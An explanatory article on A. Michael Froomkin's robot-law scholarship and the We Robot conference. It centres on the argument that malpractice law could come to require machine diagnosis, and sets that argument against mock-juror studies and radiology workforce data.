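# Michael Froomkin on robot law, medical AI liability and the We Robot conference

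## Froomkin, the We Robot conference and the idea of robot law

A. Michael Froomkin is an American legal scholar who studies how law responds to new technology. He is the Laurie Silvers and Mitchell Rubenstein Distinguished Professor at the University of Miami School of Law, where he has taught since 1992. He became known for his work on encryption and the internet. In 1995 he published a constitutional analysis of the Clipper Chip, a US government plan for encryption hardware whose keys officials could obtain. In 2000 he argued that the government had used ICANN, the private corporation that manages internet domain names, to get around the Constitution and the statute that governs federal agencies. He also founded and edits Jotwell, the "Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", an online journal where legal academics review the best new scholarship in their fields. By 2025 he was teaching a course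 on AI and robot law as well as administrative law and privacy, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025). His best-known work on AI, written with Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, examines how malpractice law will affect medicine once machines diagnose better than doctors.

Froomkin moved from internet law to robot law partly because of timing. In an interview published as his first book on the subject, GE's *Robot Law* (2016), came out, he recalled that the internet's basic technical standards were already in place when he started writing about internet law in the mid-1990s. Engineers had made choices about privacy, security and domain names whose legal consequences they could never have imagined. Robots looked likely to spread as widely as the internet had, but their standards were "not quite baked", so lawyers who arrived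 early might help engineers design around some of the legal problems. He also had a more mundane reason. Someone has to answer for it if a robot in autonomous mode runs into something, and a party that knows in advance that it will be responsible can buy insurance and build more carefully.

### We Robot

The We Robot conference grew out of this idea. It first met in 2012 at Miami's law school in Coral Gables, Florida. University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot*, the school's conference page, names only Froomkin as founder. But the journalist Wendy Grossman, who has covered nearly every meeting in her column net.wars, names three co-founders in netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026): Froomkin, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa. Froomkin's short biography calls him "a founder", which fits Grossman's account better. Grossman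 writes that the aim was to get lawyers and engineers thinking "early and long" about coming conflicts over robots. According to Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review*, a notice of the first book, Calo and Froomkin thought in 2012 that robots were roughly where the internet had been in 1988.

At We Robot, a discussant presents each paper instead of its author. According to the organizers' FAQ accompanying *WeRobot 2014 Conference Videos*, participants read the papers beforehand, the discussant summarizes and criticizes each one, the author replies briefly, and then the audience joins in. In 2014, for instance, the Yale constitutional scholar Jack Balkin introduced *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, by Kerr and Carissima Mathen. The arrangement seems well suited to a mixed audience, since the first person to explain an argument had to work it out from the page and may not agree with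 it. The 2026 program still assigned a discussant to every session.

The conference's subject has changed much more than its format. In netwars' *Predatory inclusion*, Grossman looked back from the 2025 meeting and described an early enthusiasm for robots that waned as big data and generative AI came in. Participants at the first meeting asked what difference robots make. The engineer Bill Smart answered that a robot is a really fancy hammer, which gave Grossman the title of her report for the Open Rights Group, *A really fancy hammer with a gun*. One puzzle that year was whether police who program a robot butler to ask its owner an incriminating question violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unlawful searches or the Fifth's ban on forced self-incrimination.

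By 2013 participants were already imagining a robot dog that begs its owner to pay for a better subscription. In 2016 Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In 2019 AI, which one speaker described as a "pile of math that does some stuff", was a more immediate danger than robots, and in 2020 participants discussed bias embedded in historical data. Before the 2023 meeting in Boston, participants visited the robot maker Boston Dynamics and watched its humanoid Atlas do gymnastics. Grossman came away feeling that algorithms with no body had displaced the robots the conference was created to discuss.

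She calls these personal impressions. Software was a topic at the conference from early on, and what changed was probably its share of the discussion, which later grew to more than half. The 2014 program already included a paper by Kevin Bankston and Amie Stepanovich on software that scans private email. The paper argued that being read by a machine is as bad for privacy as being read by a person, and perhaps worse.

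The pandemic had pushed We Robot from April to September in 2020, and the organizers skipped 2024 to return to the old schedule. Grossman lists no conference for 2024. But the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association, planned a one-day European edition in Berlin for 17 October 2024. RAILS (2024) announced it as the conference's first visit to Europe and listed Froomkin among the North Americans due to attend. Universiteit Leiden's *ERC Safe & Sound Project attends WE ROBOT Europe and presents paper* (2024) confirms that the event took place, and Miami includes it in its list of past conferences.

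The full conference resumed in April 2025 at the University of Windsor in Ontario. Clare Huntington proposed borrowing from family law to address people's relationships with robots, because family law already has ways of thinking about emotional abuse and isolation. Kate Darling, who studies how people respond to robots, added that people believe they are talking to a chatbot when they are really talking to a company, which makes the power imbalance worse than it looks.

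The workshop day continued an older tradition of engineers showing lawyers how little a robot perceives. Six people played a robot, one as its brain and five as its sensors, and tried to find a purple shirt. The "sensors" could detect only what was within reach of their fingertips. AJung Moon, who ran the exercise with Jason Millar, described a student whose robot kept missing a croissant by 30 centimeters. A slow sensor gave it old information, so it moved half a second too early, and the student had to add a pause. Grossman argued in netwars that small engineering decisions like this one determine what the machine does, but policymakers never notice them.

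RAILS hosted We Robot in Berlin in April 2026, and Froomkin served on the program committee. The organizers made comparing different countries' regulation a main theme, as legal frameworks were, in We Robot's words, "evolving in different directions". The program ranged from police robots under the EU's AI Act to synthetic voices and large language models. Two of the papers returned to questions about physical robots in altered form. In one, Isaac Sheidlower and colleagues at Brown University compared private, corporate and public ownership of the robots that consumers will deal with. The university's center for technological responsibility also described this project (CNTR, 2026).

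Ryota Akasaka of the University of Osaka discussed the right to repair, the principle that owners should be able to fix what they have bought. Repair normally means restoring a thing to its original state, but a robot that has changed through software updates and living with someone would lose those changes. Grossman's netwars report, *The railway and the balloon* (2026), describes Tomomi Ota, who lives with a humanoid Pepper robot and takes it shopping and on public transit. Ota was shocked by the offer of an upgrade and declined it because the robot would have been given a new head.

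The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is due to host the next conference on 23 and 24 April 2027, after a workshop on 22 April. The institute's *We Robot 2027* calls it the 15th annual conference, which is correct only if 2024 is not counted.

### Robot law and the trouble with defining a robot

Robot law is the study of how existing law applies to robots and AI, and where it needs to change. Opinions differ on how much change is needed. At Windsor, the Canadian legal scholar Suzie Dunn said that much of the time new technology calls for reinterpreting existing law and, above all, enforcing it.

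Two collections that Froomkin co-edited gather much of the field's work. Calo, Froomkin and Kerr's *Robot Law* (2016) starts with how to think about robots in law, then covers liability, social meaning, law enforcement and war. One chapter describes an attempt to turn New York State traffic law into code. According to Sousa e Silva's review, also titled *Robot Law* (2016), the results were satisfactory, but a machine applying the rules could overlook relevant, unexpected circumstances.

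Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen's *Robot Law: Volume II* (2025) draws mostly on We Robot contributors, and its subjects have shifted in the same direction as the conference's. Its eleven chapters include ones on deceptive robots, platform algorithms that harm marginalized groups, AI authorship and free speech, but none is about war. The book also reprints Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's 2019 medical article, *When AIs outperform doctors*.

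Froomkin thinks software can be a robot, so an article about diagnostic software can belong in a book on robots. In the GE interview, he said that some people insist a robot must be a physical thing, but that he and his colleagues would include any software that picks up a signal and reacts to it with some effect outside the computer, as a share-trading program does. Taken literally, this very broad definition includes a thermostat. Froomkin also counts an assembly-line machine with no autonomy as a robot, but he thinks robots become legally interesting when they have some autonomy.

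Neil Richards, a privacy scholar, and Smart, the engineer, define robots differently. The opening chapter of the 2016 book describes them as non-biological autonomous agents, so a machine must be autonomous to count as a robot. At the first We Robot, Smart also stressed the robot's body: "My iPhone can't stab me in my bed." Grossman observed that an early Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, couldn't either, yet almost everyone calls it a robot. The early Roomba cleaned by bumping about at random. A modern washing machine is smarter, but few people would call it a robot.

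Calo reviewed hundreds of American cases from about sixty years and found that competing definitions of a robot had led judges to treat robots inconsistently. According to Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots*, judges tended to picture a robot as a machine with no discretion, which poorly describes systems that work by responding to their surroundings.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor and We Robot regular, said in Stanford CIS's *The Sheer Difficulty of Defining What a Robot Is* that many existing bodies of law can handle robots without a standard definition. A court deciding whether a hospital was careless does not need to know whether the hospital's software is a robot. A definition matters more when a legislature writes a rule for robots alone, because someone must then decide which machines the rule covers.

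Richards and Smart were more worried about metaphors than about definitions. They had learned from internet law that lawyers reason about new technology by comparing it with something familiar, and that a bad comparison can produce bad law. They wanted one metaphor rejected "at all costs". They call it the android fallacy, the idea that robots are just like people and that a human-shaped robot therefore differs in some way that matters from other robots. Their example compares two driverless cars, one with a hidden, built-in driving system and the other with an android at the wheel. The cars do the same job and can fail in the same ways, but someone who accepts the fallacy might hold the manufacturer less responsible for the second, as though the android shared the blame. Richards and Smart say the law should focus on what a machine does, whatever its shape. In *About Fallacies*, a Jotwell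 review of an early version of the paper, Burkert (2014) asked what fallacies scholars of internet law had encouraged in their own writings.

In the same book, Darling argues that the law might protect social robots from abuse, much as it protects animals. Her argument is about human behavior and does not depend on robots having feelings or dignity. She reasons that people who mistreat lifelike machines may become more violent toward living things, and that children may see the mistreatment. This is consistent with everything Richards and Smart say about the android chauffeur.

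Froomkin's view is close to this position. *Issues in robot law and policy* (Froomkin, 2023) surveys the field for a research handbook, and while writing it he made public a draft passage on whether the law should ever treat a robot as a person. The law now treats robots as chattels, meaning movable property, and he saw little prospect of machines earning personhood through sentience in the coming decades. He allowed that society might one day find it useful to pretend that a robot is a person, as it does with corporations, but he saw no such benefit yet and thought there should be clearer responsibility for harm by robots, "not less accountability". He also allowed that evidence might show that abusing humanlike robots makes people more abusive toward one another, which he thought would be a strong reason to ban some kinds of abuse.

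### The legal and technical terms

Most of the law in Froomkin's argument about medical AI is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay even after taking every precaution.

At Berlin, Veronica Paternolli and Calo illustrated the difference between strict liability and negligence with two nineteenth-century machines. Hot air balloons were notoriously uncontrollable, so American law made balloonists strictly liable, and anyone who came down in someone's backyard had to pay. Railways disrupted far more lives but behaved predictably, so railway companies were liable only for negligence. Paternolli and Calo would apply the railway rule to companies that deploy AI agents, provided the agents relieve people of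 the unpaid busywork that firms have pushed onto customers, such as retrieving their own bank statements. In netwars, Grossman doubted that anyone would believe a promise that agents would do this, because browsers and search engines once came with similar promises and now serve their owners.

Medical malpractice is negligence by a doctor or other medical provider. To decide whether a doctor was negligent, a court asks whether the treatment met the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field. A doctor whose treatment falls below that standard has breached a duty. The standard can rise as medicine improves, so care that was acceptable twenty years ago may be negligent now.

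Product liability is the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. In the 2016 book, F. Patrick Hubbard expects manufacturers to be liable for more accidents as people do less of the driving and other dangerous work themselves. He thinks the existing American system can handle the change. He expects evidence to be the main difficulty, because robots learn and interact with one another. He therefore wants robots to record what they do, even though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

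In the next chapter, Curtis Karnow is less confident that tort law can handle robots. Tort law depends on what people could have foreseen, and a robot that develops its own rules of thumb may do things that nobody foresaw. The kind of recorder Hubbard has in mind can show what the robot did, but not that the manufacturer should have expected it. Karnow proposes giving robots something like common sense and waiting for people to get used to them, since familiarity makes a machine's behavior easier to predict.

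Karnow's worry applies to machine learning (ML), the kind of software that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau write about. ML software learns patterns from examples, called training data, and uses those patterns to make predictions. Experts have often labeled the examples. A system that looks for tumors in scans, for instance, might learn from many thousands of earlier scans on which radiologists have marked the tumors they found. The system learns what a tumor looks like from those marks, not from a programmer's description, so it depends on the radiologists having been good at finding tumors.

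## How malpractice law could come to require machine diagnosis

In their 2019 article, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau start from the claim that, under ordinary tort law, once a machine diagnoses some condition better than doctors do, a doctor or hospital that doesn't use it will fall below the standard of care. No legislature or regulator would need to act. But the machines may not become good enough for this to happen, or the courts may not behave as the authors expect.

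### What counts as a better machine

Froomkin and colleagues assume that someday, perhaps soon, an ML system will be measurably better than humans at some specialized part of diagnosis. They also assume that specialists normally do this work away from the patient, as radiologists and pathologists do. An oncologist would consult the machine instead of a radiologist but would still treat the patient, which lets Froomkin and colleagues avoid the debate over whether fully robotic care is acceptable.

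A diagnostic system can find disease in a healthy patient (a false positive) or miss a disease (a false negative). The authors call a machine superior if it makes significantly fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, or fewer of both. Many diagnostic systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a scan counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more tumors but raises more false alarms, which makes the authors' test hard to meet. In a footnote, they allow that a court might prefer a machine with far fewer misses and slightly more false alarms, but they set this case aside as a distraction, though it may well be the usual one.

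The article's accuracy figures, from 2018 or earlier, are out of date, but they show how hard the test is to pass. One system found 92.4% of breast-cancer tumors on pathology slides, while a human pathologist found 73.2%. But the system also raised eight false alarms per image, and the authors concede that its false-positive rate was worse than a human's, so it was not superior by their own definition. Another system caught 95% of melanomas, compared with 86.6% for 58 dermatologists, but 29% of those dermatologists had less than two years' experience. The authors also cite critics who pointed out that the software had only done well on a fixed set of test images, while a dermatologist has to cope with unpredictable changes.

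A better sign for their premise came in April 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that screens for the eye disease diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. Radiology, their main example, now has more FDA-cleared AI applications than any other specialty, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. But permission to sell a tool doesn't prove that it outperforms a radiologist. The argument needs a comparison of doctors, machines and the two together on the same kind of patients, counting both false positives and false negatives. The law would require the machine if it outperformed the doctor, and would still require the doctor only if the two together outperformed the machine alone.

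### How courts adopt new technology

In 1928 a tugboat sailed the Atlantic coast without a working radio and missed the storm warnings. Coastal carriers did not generally carry radios, and courts sometimes treated the lack of a custom as a full defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected that defense. Suitable radios were inexpensive and some boats had them, and Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

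Hand later stated the idea more exactly in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of that harm, L:

B < P × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine reading costs $40 and prevents a $500,000 harm in 1 of 500 patients. Its expected benefit is $1,000 per patient, or 25 times its cost, and it would break even if it prevented the harm in only 1 of 12,500 patients. The 1 in 500 must include only patients whose disease the doctor would have missed, since the machine adds nothing for the others. False alarms would add to the cost. If the machine sent an extra 1 in 10 patients for an unnecessary $3,000 biopsy, the cost would rise by $300 per patient, to $340. Froomkin and his coauthors define "superior" strictly enough to rule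 out this complication.

Courts were slower to reason this way about doctors, who had two special protections. One was the locality rule, which compared a doctor only with doctors in the same or a similar community. In 1880, for example, a Massachusetts court held a small-town surgeon to the skill of surgeons in similar places, not that of eminent surgeons in large cities. As medical training became more uniform, courts adopted national standards for specialists, and the locality rule now applies mainly to general practitioners.

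The other protection, the custom defense, has also weakened. This is the argument that a doctor was not negligent because others in the profession do the same. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, recounts that by 2000 twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more applied a reasonable-physician standard. Other states have kept the defense. In a decision that the state's supreme court affirmed in 2017, a Wisconsin court held that customary care need not even be "scientifically tested or proven effective".

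Froomkin and colleagues use x-rays to show how quickly a new technology can become mandatory. They say courts required x-rays for fractures "very quickly" after their introduction, but the cases in their footnotes suggest a slower pace. In 1910 a Washington court would not treat the failure to take an x-ray as negligence in itself, because doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". In 1928, more than thirty years after the discovery of x-rays, an Oregon court accepted that such a failure could establish a case of negligence. The automated defibrillator is a better example, because a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed it for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on its clinical use appeared.

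The article's boldest precedent is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and a patient in that group was harmed as a result. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the test was so inexpensive and the harm so serious that the doctors should have given it, regardless of the profession's custom. The decision applied the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to medicine, but critics attacked it and no other court followed it directly. The authors call it a harbinger, which seems fair of the general trend away from custom, but it is weak evidence that a court today would overrule a whole specialty.

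Electronic fetal monitoring shows that the law can also adopt a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that monitoring the baby's heartbeat during labor would halve deaths in labor, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals used the monitors in about 85% of US births. So a court might require a diagnostic machine because of early results and go on requiring it after better studies contradict them. This is a problem for the paper's optimistic account of tort law, in which liability pushes doctors toward whatever has the lower error rate.

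### Why the machine could displace the doctor's judgment

New medical technology usually gives doctors reasons to wait. A surgeon who tries a new operation may face a claim of inadequate training, an implant may fail years later, and a small hospital may be unable to afford the latest scanner. Froomkin and colleagues argue that diagnostic software avoids most of these problems because it comes as a service. The hospital digitizes the scan and sends it to a computer anywhere. Most of the supplier's costs come from building the system, so each additional reading should be cheap, although Froomkin and colleagues call this "informed speculation". MRI became a standard diagnostic tool even though a machine can cost $3 million, because the expense is spread over many patients. A rural hospital could buy the same reading as a teaching hospital, which would remove the main justification for the locality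 rule.

Physicians Practice's *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026) reports that over two years AI spread through health care more than twice as fast as through the economy as a whole, whereas electronic health records took ten years and $27 billion in federal incentives to spread. But those AI tools include dictation and charting software, which nobody would sue a doctor for not using.

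Diagnostic software is also hard to move from one hospital to another. The authors explain that slightly different procedures can confuse an ML system, and that new or aging scanners can make retraining necessary. A careful hospital would have to test the system on its own patients first. A patient suing a hospital that never used the system would have to prove that the system would have caught the disease, which may require an exact copy of its data from that time.

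The authors expect the legal pressure to be strongest in states that hold doctors to a standard of ordinary reasonable care. In states that still accept customary practice as the standard, the law would slow adoption until most of the specialty used ML, and would then push the remaining doctors to follow. Some states also protect doctors who follow a respectable minority view in a real medical dispute. The authors think this "two schools of thought" defense would not help doctors who simply refuse to modernize.

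Once the better machine is standard, overruling it becomes legally risky for doctors. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis can argue that any competent doctor would have relied on the machine, but one who rejects a correct diagnosis has to explain to a jury why they overruled a more accurate judge of scans. A doctor who intervenes only in odd cases might be right most of the time, even if the machine is more accurate on average. But successful interventions don't lead to lawsuits, so juries see only the failures. Following the machine could still be negligent if its answer is ludicrous and any reasonable physician would have noticed.

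At first, the legal standard would probably be a machine and a doctor together. The two tend to make different mistakes, and a human can catch errors that no human would make. The authors think the pair would remain the standard as long as it was demonstrably better than the machine alone and not prohibitively expensive. When the machine alone does as well, it "becomes, or suffices to meet," the standard. If it only suffices, a hospital may drop the doctor's check. If it becomes the standard, keeping a doctor who can overrule it may be a legal risk.

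Under the Hand formula, the doctor could become legally optional even sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor's check costs $100 and prevents a $500,000 harm in 1 of 2,000 patients. The check is worth $250 per patient, more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If the machine improves until the check helps only 1 patient in 10,000, the check is worth $50, and the formula no longer requires it even though the doctor still catches some errors. This prospect leads the authors to propose a rule keeping physicians involved, because they fear that the machines would otherwise end up learning mainly from their own decisions.

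### What mock jurors have done

Juries decide whether an American doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested parts of this argument on potential jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analyzed about 1,350 of the responses, excluding the rest mostly because participants failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor who treated ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI system. The system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

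Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| What the doctor did | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Accepted advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 |
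| Rejected advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both experiments, participants judged the doctor most harshly for both rejecting the AI's advice and departing from standard care. When the AI recommended something unusual, the first group slightly favored the doctor who followed it, but the second group saw no meaningful difference. Tobia and colleagues had cited the 2019 article for the prediction that jurors would eventually just want doctors to follow the AI. Neither group judged doctors that way, because standard care still mattered to them. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, since German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. These physicians, too, rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it.

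An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in NEJM AI is closer to the article's subject because it concerned diagnosis. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The last result supports the article's warning about overruling a machine.

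Bernstein's team also found that information about the machine's errors can help the doctor. When both had missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, that varied how the radiologist worked. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist made the same mistake after reading the scan without the AI and then again with its alert. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by paying for a second reading, which is in tension with the authors' prediction that it will want to spend less on doctors.

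None of these experiments tests the central step in the article's argument, that going without the machine would itself be negligent. Researchers would need to present a case in which a better machine was available and the doctor never consulted it. Tobia and colleagues say their results cannot be used to compare doctors who receive AI advice with doctors who don't. Their participants also heard no expert witnesses, who would argue in a real trial over what a competent doctor does.

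### The new restatement and the case for using AI only to confirm

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements, summaries of the law that courts often follow but don't have to. Its members approved a new one on medical malpractice in 2024 (American Law Institute, *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025). Drafting is complete, but the official text is still being prepared (American Law Institute, *Torts*, project page). Section 5 defines reasonable care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). Under the restatement, customary medical practice is still relevant evidence, but it no longer binds the jury.

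Peters, who advised the drafters, thinks this is less radical than it sounds, because many states have already abandoned the custom standard or ignore it in practice. He supports the change partly because the custom standard protects obsolete medicine. For example, fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests.

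The restatement only partly supports Froomkin and colleagues' argument. A patient could argue that most radiologists work without the machine even though radiologists themselves no longer think this competent. But the patient could not rely on the Hand formula alone, because the test still depends on what other doctors regard as competent. A machine could be better for years before enough of them agreed. Medical Economics (2025) reported in October on focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

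W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen locate the problem in this gap between good evidence and professional acceptance. Their 2019 paper, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about existing law. It worked through eight scenarios and concluded that a doctor is liable only for departing from the standard of care and causing injury. The "safest" way to use AI is therefore as a "confirmatory tool", according to a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. A doctor who departs from ordinary care to follow the machine risks liability, so the law encourages doctors to ignore the machine exactly when it could improve on ordinary care. Gerke still recommended using AI as a confirmatory tool in an October 2025 interview with Medical Economics.

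The two positions mostly concern different times. Price, Gerke and Cohen accept that AI may eventually become part of the standard of care, as MedTech Dive reported, and Froomkin and his co-authors accept that custom can slow adoption. The objection is also weaker against diagnosis, the article's subject, than against treatment. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation to give five times the usual dose is doing something unorthodox, while a doctor who treats a bleed that an AI found on a brain scan is providing ordinary care.

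Bernstein's results also suggest that using AI only to confirm a diagnosis carries legal risk. The doctor cannot know in advance whether the AI's diagnosis will match their own. If it differs and turns out to be right, the patient's lawyer has a record of the warning, and the doctor may be worse off than if they had not used AI.

There have been few cases to settle the matter. AuntMinnie reported "essentially no case law" on medical AI at the time of the 2019 paper. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. These claims concern the use of AI, and the review states that failing to use it is not yet negligent. Seven years after the 2019 paper, its central prediction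 has not come true, though the authors gave no date for it.

### Who else might be liable

A misdiagnosed patient might also sue the machine's supplier under product liability law, though Froomkin and colleagues see several difficulties. A court would have to decide whether a diagnostic service is a product and whether a wrong answer reveals a defect. An unexpected answer doesn't necessarily mean the design is flawed, because machine learning is meant to go beyond its programming. Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice to remain the main claim while doctors treat patients, and think product liability could replace it if machines ever treat patients alone.

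*Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (Sullivan and Schweikart, 2019) describes two further obstacles. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks for the patient. Courts have also tended to treat hardware as the medical device and software as only information for the doctor. Both rules assume that a doctor makes the final decision, so they would make less sense for a machine whose diagnosis the doctor cannot safely overrule.

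In *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, Sundholm would have physicians, health systems and developers share liability as participants in a common enterprise. Nobody would have to find the one responsible party, which may be impossible when an opaque system fails and no one can tell why. This would help patients recover damages, but it would also make careful doctors pay for a supplier's mistakes.

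Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that AI developers should face strict liability at first, because society does not yet depend on AI as it depends on doctors, so having less of it would do less harm. He argues that courts should later hold developers to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on baseline standards, and to a professional malpractice standard where the work requires judgment.

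Choi's proposal is compatible with the 2019 article, because a developer can be strictly liable while a doctor has a duty to use what the developer sells. The proposal would mainly raise the price. If, to continue the invented example, a supplier had to pay for a $500,000 harm in 1 of every 5,000 readings, it would add $100 to each bill. The $40 reading would then cost $140, still far below its $1,000 benefit. The article's prediction is more threatened if suppliers cannot estimate their losses and decide not to sell, because a court can hardly blame a hospital for not buying a service that nobody offers.

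## Why the authors want a physician kept in the diagnosis

A hospital that starts using machine diagnosis will probably keep its radiologists at first to check the results. It will then pay for the doctors, the machine, and the equipment and technicians that supply the machine with data. Its costs will fall only if it employs fewer doctors. Froomkin and colleagues expect insurers to press for this once they trust the machine, and worry that medicine will eventually have too few experts left to improve the machines.

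### Fewer doctors reading more scans

After the cuts, each remaining physician would review more of the machine's diagnoses per day. The authors doubt that an overloaded reviewer could do much more than a basic reality check. That would still catch absurd answers, such as IBM Watson's suggestion on *Jeopardy!* that Toronto was a US city, but subtle errors would get through. The machine could refer only its lowest-confidence diagnoses to a physician, but then no physician would see the errors in its high-confidence ones.

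The reviewer's exposure to malpractice claims would probably stay the same. The reviewer would be one of Elish's moral crumple zones, blamed for the machine's failures and perhaps paying for them. The authors don't think this could last. Either the reviewers would rebel, or their insurance would use up much of the savings, or the machines would become so reliable that hospitals dropped the reviewers.

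Students might abandon the specialty sooner. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI put many students off radiology. The authors call Hinton's view extreme, because radiologists do more than read scans. Although they acknowledge in a footnote that US radiology programs had recently attracted their highest percentage of applicants since 2010, they still expect students to turn to other fields and hospitals to spend their training money elsewhere.

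So far, demand for human radiologists has risen instead. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that it was at an all-time high in 2025, when US diagnostic radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training places. Fortune (2026) counted about 4,333 open radiologist jobs in March 2026, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay had reached $571,000, up 9% in a year.

Student interest is harder to judge. Becker's Hospital Review's *A bottleneck exacerbating the radiologist shortage* describes a New York program where applications rose from 600 to 1,200 in seven years. But APDR, the association of radiology program directors, found 15.5% fewer applicants for 2026 than in 2023, and Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) also reported more places and fewer applicants. The decline could be an early sign of what the authors predicted. It has had little effect on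 the specialty so far, since APDR still counted 2,032 applicants for at most 1,280 places and expected only 35 to 40 places to go unfilled in the main round.

The gap is wider in fellowships, where radiologists train further in a subspecialty. According to NRMP's *2026 Radiology MRS Report* (2026), programs filled only 704 of 912 places, even though nearly 97% of applicants were matched to a place. With so many well-paid jobs open, some new radiologists may prefer to start work.

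Radiologists are overloaded, as the authors predicted, but mostly because there are more scans. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) attributes the increase partly to an aging population and partly to doctors' fear of liability. It reports that AI hasn't relieved the pressure because it needs so much oversight. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can even slow radiologists down, since they have to work out which of its findings are real. This looks like the first stage the authors predicted, in which hospitals pay for both the machine and the doctors. They expected cuts to doctors only later, so the shortage of radiologists doesn't refute the prediction, but nothing here suggests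 that the cuts have started.

### The closed loop

If the cuts do come and machines take over diagnosis in some specialty, the authors call the result a diagnostic monoculture, a medical and legal system that has standardized on one mechanized way of diagnosing. They worry about where such a system would get new information.

Their main example is a new scanner that takes sharper images. A radiologist who could recognize tumors on the old images would have little trouble with the new ones, and might even see things that used to be invisible. But the sharper images would be completely new to an ML system, so experts would have to label a large number of them to retrain it. If machines have been making the diagnoses for long enough, those experts may no longer exist. The same problem arises if doctors want the system to find smaller tumors, or if they change their minds about what counts as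 a disease.

Researchers can sometimes use an old diagnostic system to train a new one. To build a better system for detecting skin cancer, they could photograph the same patch of skin with the old and new cameras, then label the new picture with the old system's diagnosis. With CT scans, this would expose many patients to a second dose of radiation. The new system would also learn the old one's mistakes, because nobody would have corrected the labels.

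The problem gets worse if the machine also chooses the treatment, because new training data then come mainly from its own earlier decisions. If it always recommends a certain drug for some type of cancer, doctors will never get new data on whether radiation would have worked better. The machine could be wrong for years without its records showing it. The authors admit that human doctors have a similar problem, since it would be unethical to withhold treatment from patients with deadly diseases just to have a control group. But doctors disagree with one another, and some will try other treatments.

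The authors say that in a closed loop, nobody could be confident the machine would stay as good as it was when medicine adopted it, and that even if it did, it might stop improving. They don't claim that the loop must make it worse. An AI that plays Go can get better by playing against itself because the rules define exactly what winning is, but there is no comparable way to score a diagnosis.

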